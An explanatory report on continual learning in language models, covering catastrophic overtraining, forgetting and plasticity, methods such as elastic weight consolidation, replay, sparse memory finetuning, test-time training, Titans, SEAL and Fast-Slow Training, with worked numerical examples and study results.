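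In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on general reasoning questions, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it was no better than a version with half as much pretraining.

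Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They found it in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion tokens, but not in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion. Both results are compatible with the power law, which predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 9 trillion for the larger one. This is weak support, though, because the two studies measured different things. The language experiment measured only how fast a model learned Vietnamese, while fine-tuned models can also do worse because they forget what they learned earlier.

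Forgetting seems to account for much of the overtraining effect. When Springer and colleagues taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining did not reduce its score on the new task but did reduce some scores on text. They also ran a more controlled experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, choosing the best learning rate for each version and task. Very long pretraining eventually made the model worse at two of the six new tasks, and in four of the six, fine-tuning left it worse at predicting ordinary web text.

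They explain this by a growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. If they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, it did more damage to models with more pretraining. They derived the same pattern mathematically for a simplified two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ reduces the loss by $\sigma^2$. But if noise of size $\gamma$ then disturbs the weights of a network of width $d$, the new feature adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the damage, so the net change in the loss is

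$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss after the noise by 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The network would have done better after the noise if pretraining had stopped before it learned the weaker feature.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the sensitivity mainly to the learning rate. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in a region where the loss curves more steeply. A fine-tuning step of a given size then changes the model's features more. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, forgetting after fine-tuning suddenly increased at the point in pretraining where the developers began lowering the learning rate.

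On this account, overtraining is close to the opposite of lost plasticity. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as "shifted towards plasticity", because the models change too easily and overwrite what they learned earlier. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't proved that lowering the learning rate causes this sensitivity. Lowering the rate is probably not the whole explanation, since Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for every model in their controlled experiment and still found that models trained on more tokens were more sensitive. It also can't explain the decline in the Vietnamese probes, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up.

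Changes to the training procedure can reduce the damage. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models pretrained at a constant learning rate did better after fine-tuning, even though lowering the rate could give better results before fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that moving gradually from pretraining text to instructions during fine-tuning, or mixing some pretraining text into the new data, reduced the harm from overtraining. This resembles Liu and Mou's finding that small networks cope better with gradual change.

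### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay often helps small networks stay plastic, and language models are already trained with it, typically at a strength of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested whether that strength is enough. They pretrained models of 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including medical questions, mathematics and safety.

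With 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, a strength of 1.0 gave the best average results on the reasoning tasks for all four models. With 140 tokens per parameter, tested on one 1-billion-parameter model, the best strength was 0.3. The model's pretraining loss was slightly higher at 0.3 than at the usual 0.1 (2.621 instead of 2.609), but it did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Even a strength of 1.0, which raised the loss to 2.706, gave better results than 0.1. Choosing the strength with the lowest pretraining loss would therefore have produced the model that learned the later tasks least well.

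Han and colleagues suggest several reasons. Stronger weight decay made it easier to separate kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, using a weighted sum of the model's activations, so fine-tuning could build on features that already existed. Weight decay also reduced the rank of some attention weights by about half. In small networks, low rank in the activations often accompanies a loss of plasticity, so this result is another reason not to treat rank as a general measure of the ability to learn.

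The experiment leaves open whether stronger weight decay prevents a decline during long training. Han and colleagues compared models by their scores after a single round of fine-tuning, and a model can score well because it had already learned something useful. Their longest runs used 140 tokens per parameter, while the turning points in the language experiment came after 1,900 or more. They also warn that for very large or heavily trained models, the lower pretraining loss from weaker weight decay may matter more. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the standard weight decay of 0.1, and repeating their experiment with 0.3 or 1.0 would be a straightforward test.

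### Learning eight tasks while rehearsing old ones

In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) studied systems that can store much of their old training data. Storage is cheaper than computing time, so a developer can mix old examples into each new task to prevent forgetting. This worked in tests with photographs, but the network became less accurate on new categories as the researchers stored more old examples.

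This is partly because new examples make up a smaller share of the training data. If a network keeps the data from nine earlier tasks of equal size, only a tenth of its data for the next task is new. But a network that restarted from its original weights before each task reached a lower training loss, so the network's history also mattered.

Cho and colleagues propose a method that trains briefly on the new task, then ranks the weights by the strength and consistency of their gradients. It keeps the new values of the top 20% and moves the others halfway back to their values before the task. For the rest of training, it averages the weights over time, which helps preserve older knowledge. In one comparison with 200 stored photographs per category, the full method was 73.6% accurate. Accuracy was 72.3% without the partial reset and 70.8% without the averaging, so the averaging contributed more.

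They also tested the method on the language model Llama 3.2, with eight tasks in a row. Its final scores were 2–9% higher than those of methods that train a separate model for each task and combine them afterwards. However, these scores reflect both learning and forgetting, so they don't measure plasticity alone. The evidence that rehearsal reduces plasticity came from the image networks.

### No public test at frontier scale

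By early October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of the language experiment. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) provides some independent evidence that larger models decline more slowly. In its experiments, the rate at which language models lost their ability to learn fell from 0.69 at 70 million parameters to 0.16 at 410 million, on the paper's own scale. These experiments don't test the power law.

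Some released models have already trained past the point where the power law predicts a decline. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the law puts that point at about 10 trillion for a model of its size. Nobody seems to have published the measurements needed to tell whether Llama-3-8B has lost plasticity. Researchers would need to take versions of the model saved throughout pretraining and train each for the same time on the same unfamiliar material.

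No public study has done this for a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, or followed such a model through the hundreds of successive updates that continual learning after deployment would involve. The effect of long reinforcement learning is also largely unknown, because these studies used next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning. The companies that train frontier models could run such tests on their own saved versions but have not published any results.

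## Why does new learning erase old knowledge?

A network stores different skills in the same weights, so changing a weight to learn a new task can damage an old one. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number 1, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. After one round of training on sums involving the number 2, it could no longer answer the old sums. Training on both sets together avoided this problem.

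### Interference between gradients

Suppose a network with two weights has learned task A, whose loss is $5(w_1-1)^2$. This loss is zero when $w_1 = 1$, whatever the value of $w_2$. Task B's loss is $(w_1+w_2)^2$, which is zero when the weights add up to zero. The network starts learning B at (1, 0), where A's loss is 0 and B's is 1.

B's gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent on B lowers both by the same amount and stops at (0.5, −0.5). B's loss is now 0, but A's has risen to 1.25. The network has partly forgotten A, even though the weights (1, −1) would have satisfied both tasks. Training on B alone does not favor that solution, because B's loss is 0 at both points.

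If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two losses, a small step on B with learning rate $\eta$ changes A's loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is negative, learning B makes A worse. At (1, 0), A's gradient is zero, so a tiny first step does almost no harm to A. At (0.9, −0.1), the gradients are (−1, 0) and (1.6, 1.6), and their dot product is −1.6. Training on A would push $w_1$ back up, but the training data no longer includes examples of A.

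### Elastic weight consolidation

One way to protect A is to make its most important weights harder to move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, did this with a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network learns B, EWC minimizes

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (w_i - w_{A,i})^2$$

Here $w_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after learning A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters. $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information matrix and estimates how sharply A's loss rises when that weight moves. In the example, $F_1$ is 10 and $F_2$ is 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is $5(w_1-1)^2$, the same as A's loss, so training ends at (1, −1), which solves both tasks. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were both 10, training would stop at about (0.86, −0.14), with B's loss still at 0.51.

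Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained a network on a series of scrambled-digit tasks. Plain gradient descent caused severe forgetting. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. EWC let it learn new tasks and remember old ones.

The researchers also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with human-level play or better worth 1 point per game. Agents without EWC never learned more than one game at a time and scored below 1 in total, while those with EWC learned several. The agents with EWC also remembered games with the help of a few separate weights for each game, a store of recent experience from each, and a module that recognized which game they were playing.

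EWC can reduce plasticity somewhat. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and found much less forgetting but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks. One possible reason is that EWC considers each weight separately. Suppose a network has learned only B and its two weights are (1, −1). They could move to (2, −2) without harming B, but EWC would penalize both changes because changing either weight alone would harm B.

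### When no free direction is left

In the two-weight network, only the weights (1, −1) satisfy both A and B. If the network must then learn task C, which requires $w_2 = 0$, no weights can satisfy all three. With a loss of $w_2^2$ for C, the total loss is lowest at about (0.91, −0.45), where B and C each have a loss of about 0.21. A stronger penalty would protect the old tasks only by making the network worse at C.

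Large networks have many more directions in which their weights can change without disrupting old tasks, so new tasks are less likely to conflict with old ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that a network used largely separate weights in its early layers for very different scramblings of the digits, but shared weights near the output. However, extra weights don't help if two tasks require different answers to the same input. The network then needs information about which task it is doing, or it has to give up one of the answers.

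### Replaying old data

Replay mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. In the two-weight example, training on A and B together leads to (1, −1), because A's gradient pulls $w_1$ back whenever B's gradient pushes it away. Unlike EWC, replay doesn't have to estimate which weights are important.

Replaying all the earlier data with each new task soon requires much more training. For ten tasks of equal size, a network needs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of training instead of 10, and for 100 tasks it needs 5,050 instead of 100. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data would keep growing. Kanan argues in *Continual Learning Beyond Forgetting* that computation is now the main constraint, so researchers should judge methods by how much a model retains per unit of computation, and by how much its old knowledge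 helps with new tasks on the same basis.

Replaying only a small sample of the old data takes less compute, but the sample can be hard to choose. A language model goes through several rounds of training, and its developer may need examples that preserve both its general knowledge and its ability to follow instructions. Replay can also make a network less plastic, as Cho and colleagues found with image networks.

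### Low-rank adapters and sparse memory

Another approach is to change only a small part of the network. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 32, $B$ and $A$ together contain only 131,072. But having fewer trainable numbers doesn't guarantee less forgetting. In the two-weight example, an adapter that could only move both weights together would still end at (0.5, −0.5), while one that could change only $w_2$ would reach (1, −1).

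Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to select weights that old knowledge rarely uses. They replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, from which each token retrieves a few dozen. Updating every slot that the model used on new text still caused forgetting, because some of those slots had general purposes, such as handling grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot the score

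$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the current batch uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000 in the experiments), and $n_i$ is how many of them use the slot. For example, a slot that accounts for 2% of current use but appears in every ordinary batch scores zero. One that accounts for 0.5% and appears in only nine ordinary batches scores 0.023. Training then changes only the slots with the highest scores.

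In one experiment, models with 1.3 billion parameters were taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Sparse memory finetuning changed only 500 memory slots per step and taught the models at least as many of the facts as the other methods did. The table shows how much each method lowered the models' scores on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions.

| Method | Fall in score |
|---|---|
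| Training all weights | 89% |
| Low-rank adapters | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

All three methods could also learn equally well from Wikipedia passages, but sparse memory finetuning again caused the least forgetting. In these tests, it therefore prevented most of the forgetting without reducing plasticity. The methods used different optimizers, whichever worked best for each, but sparse memory finetuning still caused less forgetting when all three used AdamW, a version of Adam.

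Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with the memory already in place, whereas *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models. It also reported rapid learning with minimal forgetting. Both studies mainly tested factual questions, so they provide little evidence about learning new skills. It is also unclear how well the method would work over a much longer stream, since updating 500 slots per step could change up to half of the memory in 1,000 steps.

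### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training data can matter as much as the choice of weights. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers from an outside source, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to do mathematics, answer science questions and use software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in a simulation.

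Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while leaving earlier abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting, especially when the new task was mathematics, where performance on other tests fell sharply for even small gains.

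Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a model has to answer with any even digit and currently answers 2 with a probability of 60%, 4 with 20% and 3 with 20%. It could become fully correct by dropping the 3 and raising 2 to 75% and 4 to 25%, which gives a divergence of 0.22 from the old distribution. Training on a supervised dataset where the answer is always 4 would also make the model fully correct, but with a divergence of 1.61. Reinforcement learning tends to find the closer solution because it samples answers that are already likely under the model.

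To test this explanation, the researchers used a small network that had learned to recognize clothes and to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement explained.

| Measured change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model to new | 96% |
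| KL divergence, new model to original | 93% |
| Weights, scaled by Fisher information | 58% |
| Activations | 52–55% |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 34% |

Measuring the KL divergence requires only inputs from the new task, so a developer can monitor it without old data. In the language models, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, even with the Fisher scaling that EWC uses, which suggests that penalizing weight changes may often restrict harmless ones.

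Further experiments tested whether reinforcement learning's advantage comes from learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. An on-policy method that used only correct answers did about as well as standard reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. With the small network, supervised training on the correct answers closest to the original model's behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore comes from the data and does not require reinforcement learning.

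Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof defines closeness as the divergence from the new model to the original, but divergence in the opposite direction predicted forgetting slightly better. They don't know why a large divergence on a new task damages old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for frontier models. Staying close to the original model can also limit learning. If a model almost never produces the right answer, reinforcement learning on its own samples will find few correct answers to reward.

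### Recognizing the current task

A network may not need to overwrite an old answer if it can distinguish the contexts where a new one applies. For example, a model that has learned "football" as the American sport might then train on British news. If it detects that the text is British, it can learn that the word means soccer there without losing the American meaning.

Stephanie Chan presented results on a similar idea in a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. She hypothesizes that in-context learning helps a model infer the current task more accurately, so training can target its weight updates better. In-context learning would then complement weight changes instead of replacing them. The talk's abstract includes no measurements, so it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

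*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) reports that methods with no signal about the current task forgot substantially, while methods that used such a signal forgot nothing. Its claim that forgetting is always at its maximum without such a signal is too strong, because EWC satisfies both tasks in the two-weight example without one.

Tasks can also interfere within the context. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis in which later tasks change how much the model relies on earlier ones. More context reduces random error but does not eliminate this forgetting, which is worse when tasks are statistically similar.

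### Learning in a changing world

A method can prevent forgetting by learning very little, so researchers have begun to test whether systems become more competent over time, a shift that Hou and colleagues also describe. *Continual Learning Bench*, for example, tests whether systems improve with experience in six areas, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the model in stages and tested it on all the stages after each one. This showed whether new training damaged earlier skills and whether it prepared the model for later stages.

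In one test, a model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. Only one training method, self-distillation, left all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trains the model on new material while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version.

Another test used company reports from 2015 to 2020 to predict whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. Self-distillation again did well, reaching about 62% accuracy on future years, while reinforcement learning got worse because the rewards were so noisy. But each year had only 50 test reports, so the standard error for a single year is about seven percentage points.

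The researchers also tested chains of tasks in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. A written playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's completion rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40%. Success remained low on ten-step chains.

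When facts change, a model must replace some of its knowledge and keep the rest. One experiment trained a model on facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, then tested it on both those facts and facts that had stayed the same. At first, self-distillation seemed to halve the score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. However, many of the supposed changes were only differences in formatting. In a cleaned version of the test, the loss disappeared, but neither self-distillation nor ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the changed facts. Reinforcement learning raised the score on changed facts from 0.17 to about 0.22 while preserving the unchanged ones.

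The cleaned results suggest that a model can update facts without losing others, but the improvement was small and came from a single run. Ordinary fine-tuning also used a very low learning rate because the model collapsed at higher ones, so it may have stayed stable by learning less. Looking up current facts doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) found that most existing methods, including basic systems that retrieve documents and several that train the model, struggled when facts kept changing.

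## Which systems change their own weights while in use?

No widely used chatbot appears to change its weights as people use it. Several research systems do update their weights while they read a text or work through new tasks. The table compares five of these systems.

| System | What changes | Signal | How often | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test-time training | Some layers in the last quarter of the network | Errors in predicting the current text | About every 1,000 tokens | The next text starts from the original weights |
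| Titans | A small memory module | Errors in recalling stored associations | After each chunk of text | Changes last for the session unless the operator saves them |
| Hope (Nested Learning) | Nearly all weights | Errors on the current text | Often in some parts, rarely in others | Changes last for the session unless the operator saves them |
| SEAL | The model's weights | Training text that the model wrote itself | When new material arrives | Changes are permanent |
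| Fast-Slow Training | All weights and a set of prompts | Rewards and written feedback | Weights at every step, prompts every six steps | Changes are permanent |

### Deployed products

In early 2026, Transformer reported that deployed models had frozen weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay from around the same time, likewise found no frontier model that learned by changing its weights in use. Both accounts come from outside the companies that develop the models, and a developer could have changed its practice since then without announcing it.

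Chatbot memory stores notes outside the model's weights. Customers can pay to change a model's behavior. On Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, they can train low-rank adapters for Gemini, but they supply the data and decide when to train. Social media feeds, which adjust to users' interests in real time, are the closest thing to continual learning in wide use, according to the publication Transformer.

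Cost is one reason to keep weights frozen. A provider can process many users' requests together because they all use the same weights. If each conversation changed the weights, the provider would need to store a separate copy of the changed part for every user. A full copy of 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes, so full copies for a million users would take 16 petabytes. The essay therefore predicts that the first products whose weights change in use will either share one set of updates among many users or serve companies that pay for a model continually trained on their own code and documents.

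### Test-time training

Test-time training updates some or all of a model's weights while it processes an input. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) used it in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* to reduce the computation a language model needs to read long texts. In an ordinary transformer, every new token attends to all the earlier ones, so each token requires more computation as the text grows. Their model attends only to about the last 8,000 tokens and stores information about the earlier ones in its weights.

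The model reads about 1,000 tokens at a time and tries to predict each one from those before it. It then takes one gradient step on its average error and uses the new weights for the next batch:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $b$ is the number of tokens in a batch and $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. A text of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. When the model writes a long answer, it also trains on its own output each time that output fills a batch.

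Only the ordinary layers in the last quarter of the network change. The attention layers stay frozen because updating them made training unstable. Each updated block also has a second ordinary layer that stays frozen to preserve knowledge from pretraining.

Ordinary pretraining optimizes weights to predict well immediately, but this model needs weights that predict well after a few updates, and the best starting points can differ. Suppose one kind of text has the loss $(w-3)^2$ and another has $0.1(w+1)^2$. Without updates, the best compromise is $w \approx 2.6$. If the model will take one gradient step on whichever text it gets, with a learning rate of 0.25, the best starting point is about 1.9. That step halves the distance to the best weight for the first text but shortens the distance for the second by only 5%, so it helps to start closer to the second text's best weight.

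Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate the updates during pretraining and adjust the starting weights to minimize the loss as the updates proceed. This requires gradients of gradients, because the updates depend on gradients. They call the method end-to-end because it uses the same objective in training and in reading. In a small test with all attention removed, updating a conventionally trained model helped only slightly, while a model trained end-to-end came close to one with full attention.

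The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. Test-time training gave a lower loss than full attention, and kept that advantage as texts grew to 128,000 tokens. At that length it also ran 2.7 times as fast on an Nvidia H100 chip. Two competing designs that also use a constant amount of computation per token, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind on longer texts.

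The method compresses the text and discards much of it, so a lower average loss doesn't mean that the model can recall a particular detail, such as a phone number from 100,000 tokens ago. It also starts every new text from the same weights, so nothing carries over from the previous one. By Hou and colleagues' standard, the system therefore adapts during use but does not learn from it.

### Titans and Nested Learning

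Titans, a design that Google researchers published in December 2024, restricts the updates to a small memory module beside a frozen core model. For each piece of text, the system computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the information to store under it. The module $g$, with weights $W$, learns to produce the value $v$ from the key $k$. In its basic form, according to Tandon and colleagues, this kind of memory takes gradient steps on the loss

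$$\ell(W) = \|g(k; W) - v\|^2$$

Surprising input causes larger updates. Suppose the module has a single weight, currently 2, which it multiplies by the key to predict the value. If the key is 1 and the value is 2.1, the gradient is 2 × (2 − 2.1) × 1 = −0.2, so the memory barely changes. If the value is 5, the gradient is −6 and the step is 30 times as large. The module also keeps a running average of recent gradients, so a surprising input keeps affecting the updates for a while. Old associations gradually fade. Pretraining determines how fast the module stores and forgets.

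In one version of Titans, the model queries the module before processing each new segment of text and places the results in front of the segment, where attention can use them like ordinary tokens. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Titans did about as well as strong competitors on ordinary language tests and better on long texts. On BABILong, which tests the ability to combine facts scattered through a long text, a fine-tuned version stayed above 90% accuracy with a million tokens. The largest model in these experiments had only 760 million parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens.

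The memory stays the same size however long the text is. In exchange, the system has to compute gradients while it is in use and store a running average as large as the module, and the operator has to keep a separate module for each session. Even so, Google's Jeff Dean has mentioned that future Gemini models could incorporate Titans, according to the essay.

Some of the same researchers developed Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025. It treats a standard transformer as having two extremes of speed, with attention adapting to every token and the weights never changing during use. Their model, Hope, adds intermediate speeds by passing information through a chain of blocks, each of which accumulates gradients over a chunk of text and updates its weights at the end of the chunk. For example, over 100,000 tokens, a block with chunks of 1,000 tokens would update 100 times, and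 one with chunks of 50,000 would update twice. The fast blocks pick up new information, and the slow ones are meant to retain long-term knowledge. Hope also learns to adjust its own keys, values and learning rates as it processes text.

The experiment most relevant to existing language models started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The researchers replaced its layers with blocks that update at different speeds and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. They then gave it material on two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost most of its ability to translate the first language after receiving the second. With blocks at three speeds, it translated almost as well as when it had learned only one language.

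The full Hope model, which doesn't use standard attention, was trained with up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. It did better than transformers on standard language tests but worse at recalling details from short texts. On BABILong, it stayed above 90% accuracy with inputs of 10 million tokens, but only after fine-tuning, which its slowest blocks needed to adapt to the task.

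These tests mainly measured how well the models retained information. The news outlet Transformer points out that they didn't test whether Hope could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, a continual learning researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, told the outlet that the idea wasn't new and probably just reduced forgetting a little. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that his results were enough to solve continual learning. Hope would be harder to serve to many users than Titans, because almost all of Hope's weights can change in each session.

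### SEAL

SEAL (self-adapting language models) changes a model's weights permanently. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced it in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model writes its own training material, which the researchers call a self-edit, and learns by trial and error which self-edits work:

1. The model receives new material, such as a passage of text, and writes several self-edits. A self-edit can restate the passage, spell out its implications, and choose settings such as the learning rate.
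2. For each self-edit, a training program fine-tunes the model on it, giving new weights $\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, \text{self-edit})$, where $\theta$ stands for the current weights and SFT for supervised fine-tuning.
3. Each updated version takes a test on the new material.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write self-edits like those that improved the score.

For example, a self-edit of a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 might add that the bridge turned 50 in 1982. Writing out such implications may help the model use a new fact instead of only reciting it.

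According to MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, SEAL improved accuracy on questions by nearly 15% and raised the success rate on some skill-learning tasks by more than 50%. A small model trained this way did better than much larger ones. But as the model updated repeatedly, it slowly got worse at earlier tasks. Zweiger said fully deployed self-adapting models were still far off.

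Teaching the model to write good self-edits takes a lot of compute because the system has to fine-tune and test the model once for every candidate. Trying five self-edits for each of 1,000 passages takes 5,000 rounds of fine-tuning. The system also needs a test for each passage, whereas test-time training needs only the text.

In SEAL and the follow-up study *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model can choose only the training data and some settings, and a fixed procedure then updates the weights. The follow-up notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its software.

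### Fast-Slow Training

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that reinforcement learning alone has to store everything in the weights, including tips that matter for only one task. Their method, Fast-Slow Training (FST), stores some of that information in prompts, which are easy to change, so that the weights can change less.

Every six training steps, an algorithm called GEPA improves the prompts. A separate language model reads the attempts of the model being trained, including the errors, and suggests changes to the instructions. GEPA keeps up to eight prompts that work well on different problems. During the next six steps, the model attempts each problem eight times, with the attempts divided evenly among the prompts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to favor attempts that did better than average for their problem.

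The main tests compared FST with reinforcement learning alone. They used Qwen3-8B, except in mathematics, where they used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B's base version. The table shows how much less training FST needed to match reinforcement learning's best accuracy, and the accuracy each method would eventually reach, estimated from a curve fitted to its results.

| Task | Reduction in steps | Reduction in attempts | Ceiling, reinforcement learning | Ceiling, FST |
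|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 3.0 times | 51% | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times | 16% | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against several sources | 3.0 times | 51% | 17.3% | 25.0% |

FST was therefore three times as efficient on two of the three tasks, counting only training steps. Testing the prompts requires extra attempts, and counting these reduces the advantage to about twofold, or 1.2-fold in mathematics. Each step also takes longer. On the program task, a step took 329 seconds instead of 163, so FST needed about two thirds of the time despite taking a third as many steps. Reusing attempts from the prompt tests made each step about 30% faster on the claim-checking task. The language model that suggested prompts cost less than $10 per training run.

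The fitted ceilings are less certain than the savings. In another comparison on the claim-checking task, reinforcement learning reached 19.7%, above its fitted ceiling, and FST reached 22.9%, so the measured gap was 3.2 percentage points instead of 7.7.

Part of the benefit comes from adapting prompts and weights to each other. On the program task, optimizing a prompt once before reinforcement learning gave 41.5% accuracy, about the same as reinforcement learning alone (41.4%), while FST reached 43.7%. On the claim-checking task, the complete system got 21.2% right, compared with 11.6% for its weights without the new prompt and 10.6% for the new prompt with the original weights. In mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from the weights.

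Written feedback seems to help most when a model almost never succeeds at first. On an artificial task of finding a path through a network, reinforcement learning made almost no progress for about 250 steps because it had hardly any successes to reward. FST began to succeed after about 50 steps, since the feedback showed where a path had gone wrong.

The researchers also measured how far each model had moved from the original, using the KL divergence, which predicted forgetting well in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. When both methods had reached the same accuracy, the divergence was up to 70% lower with FST. This is only indirect evidence that FST causes less forgetting. On tests outside the training task, FST did about as well as reinforcement learning, so the lower divergence brought no clear advantage there.

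To test plasticity, Tiwari and colleagues trained models on one task with either reinforcement learning or FST, then trained all of them on claim checking with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the first task was mathematics, the reinforcement learning model fell to about 0% on claim checking within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400 steps, while the FST model learned almost as well as a model with no earlier training. When the first task was physics, the difference was smaller, with 19.9% for the reinforcement learning model and 24.2% for the FST model.

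FST preserved plasticity in both cases, though both used the same second task. The collapse after mathematics may have a different cause from the loss of plasticity in small networks. A model that gets every answer wrong receives no useful reward, so it can stop improving even if its weights could still fit correct examples.

In another experiment, the task changed every 200 steps during a single run, from claim checking to predicting program outputs and then to physics. On the second task, FST improved accuracy by 21.3 points, compared with 2.6 for reinforcement learning. This setup more closely resembles continual learning, but the researchers still chose the tasks and supplied a way to score the answers. A deployed model would have to get such feedback from its ordinary work.

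### Language models that edit other models

In November 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved another language model by editing its weights directly, without gradient descent. The claim comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post that Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published on 2 November. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarizes their experiments and repeats them with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor.

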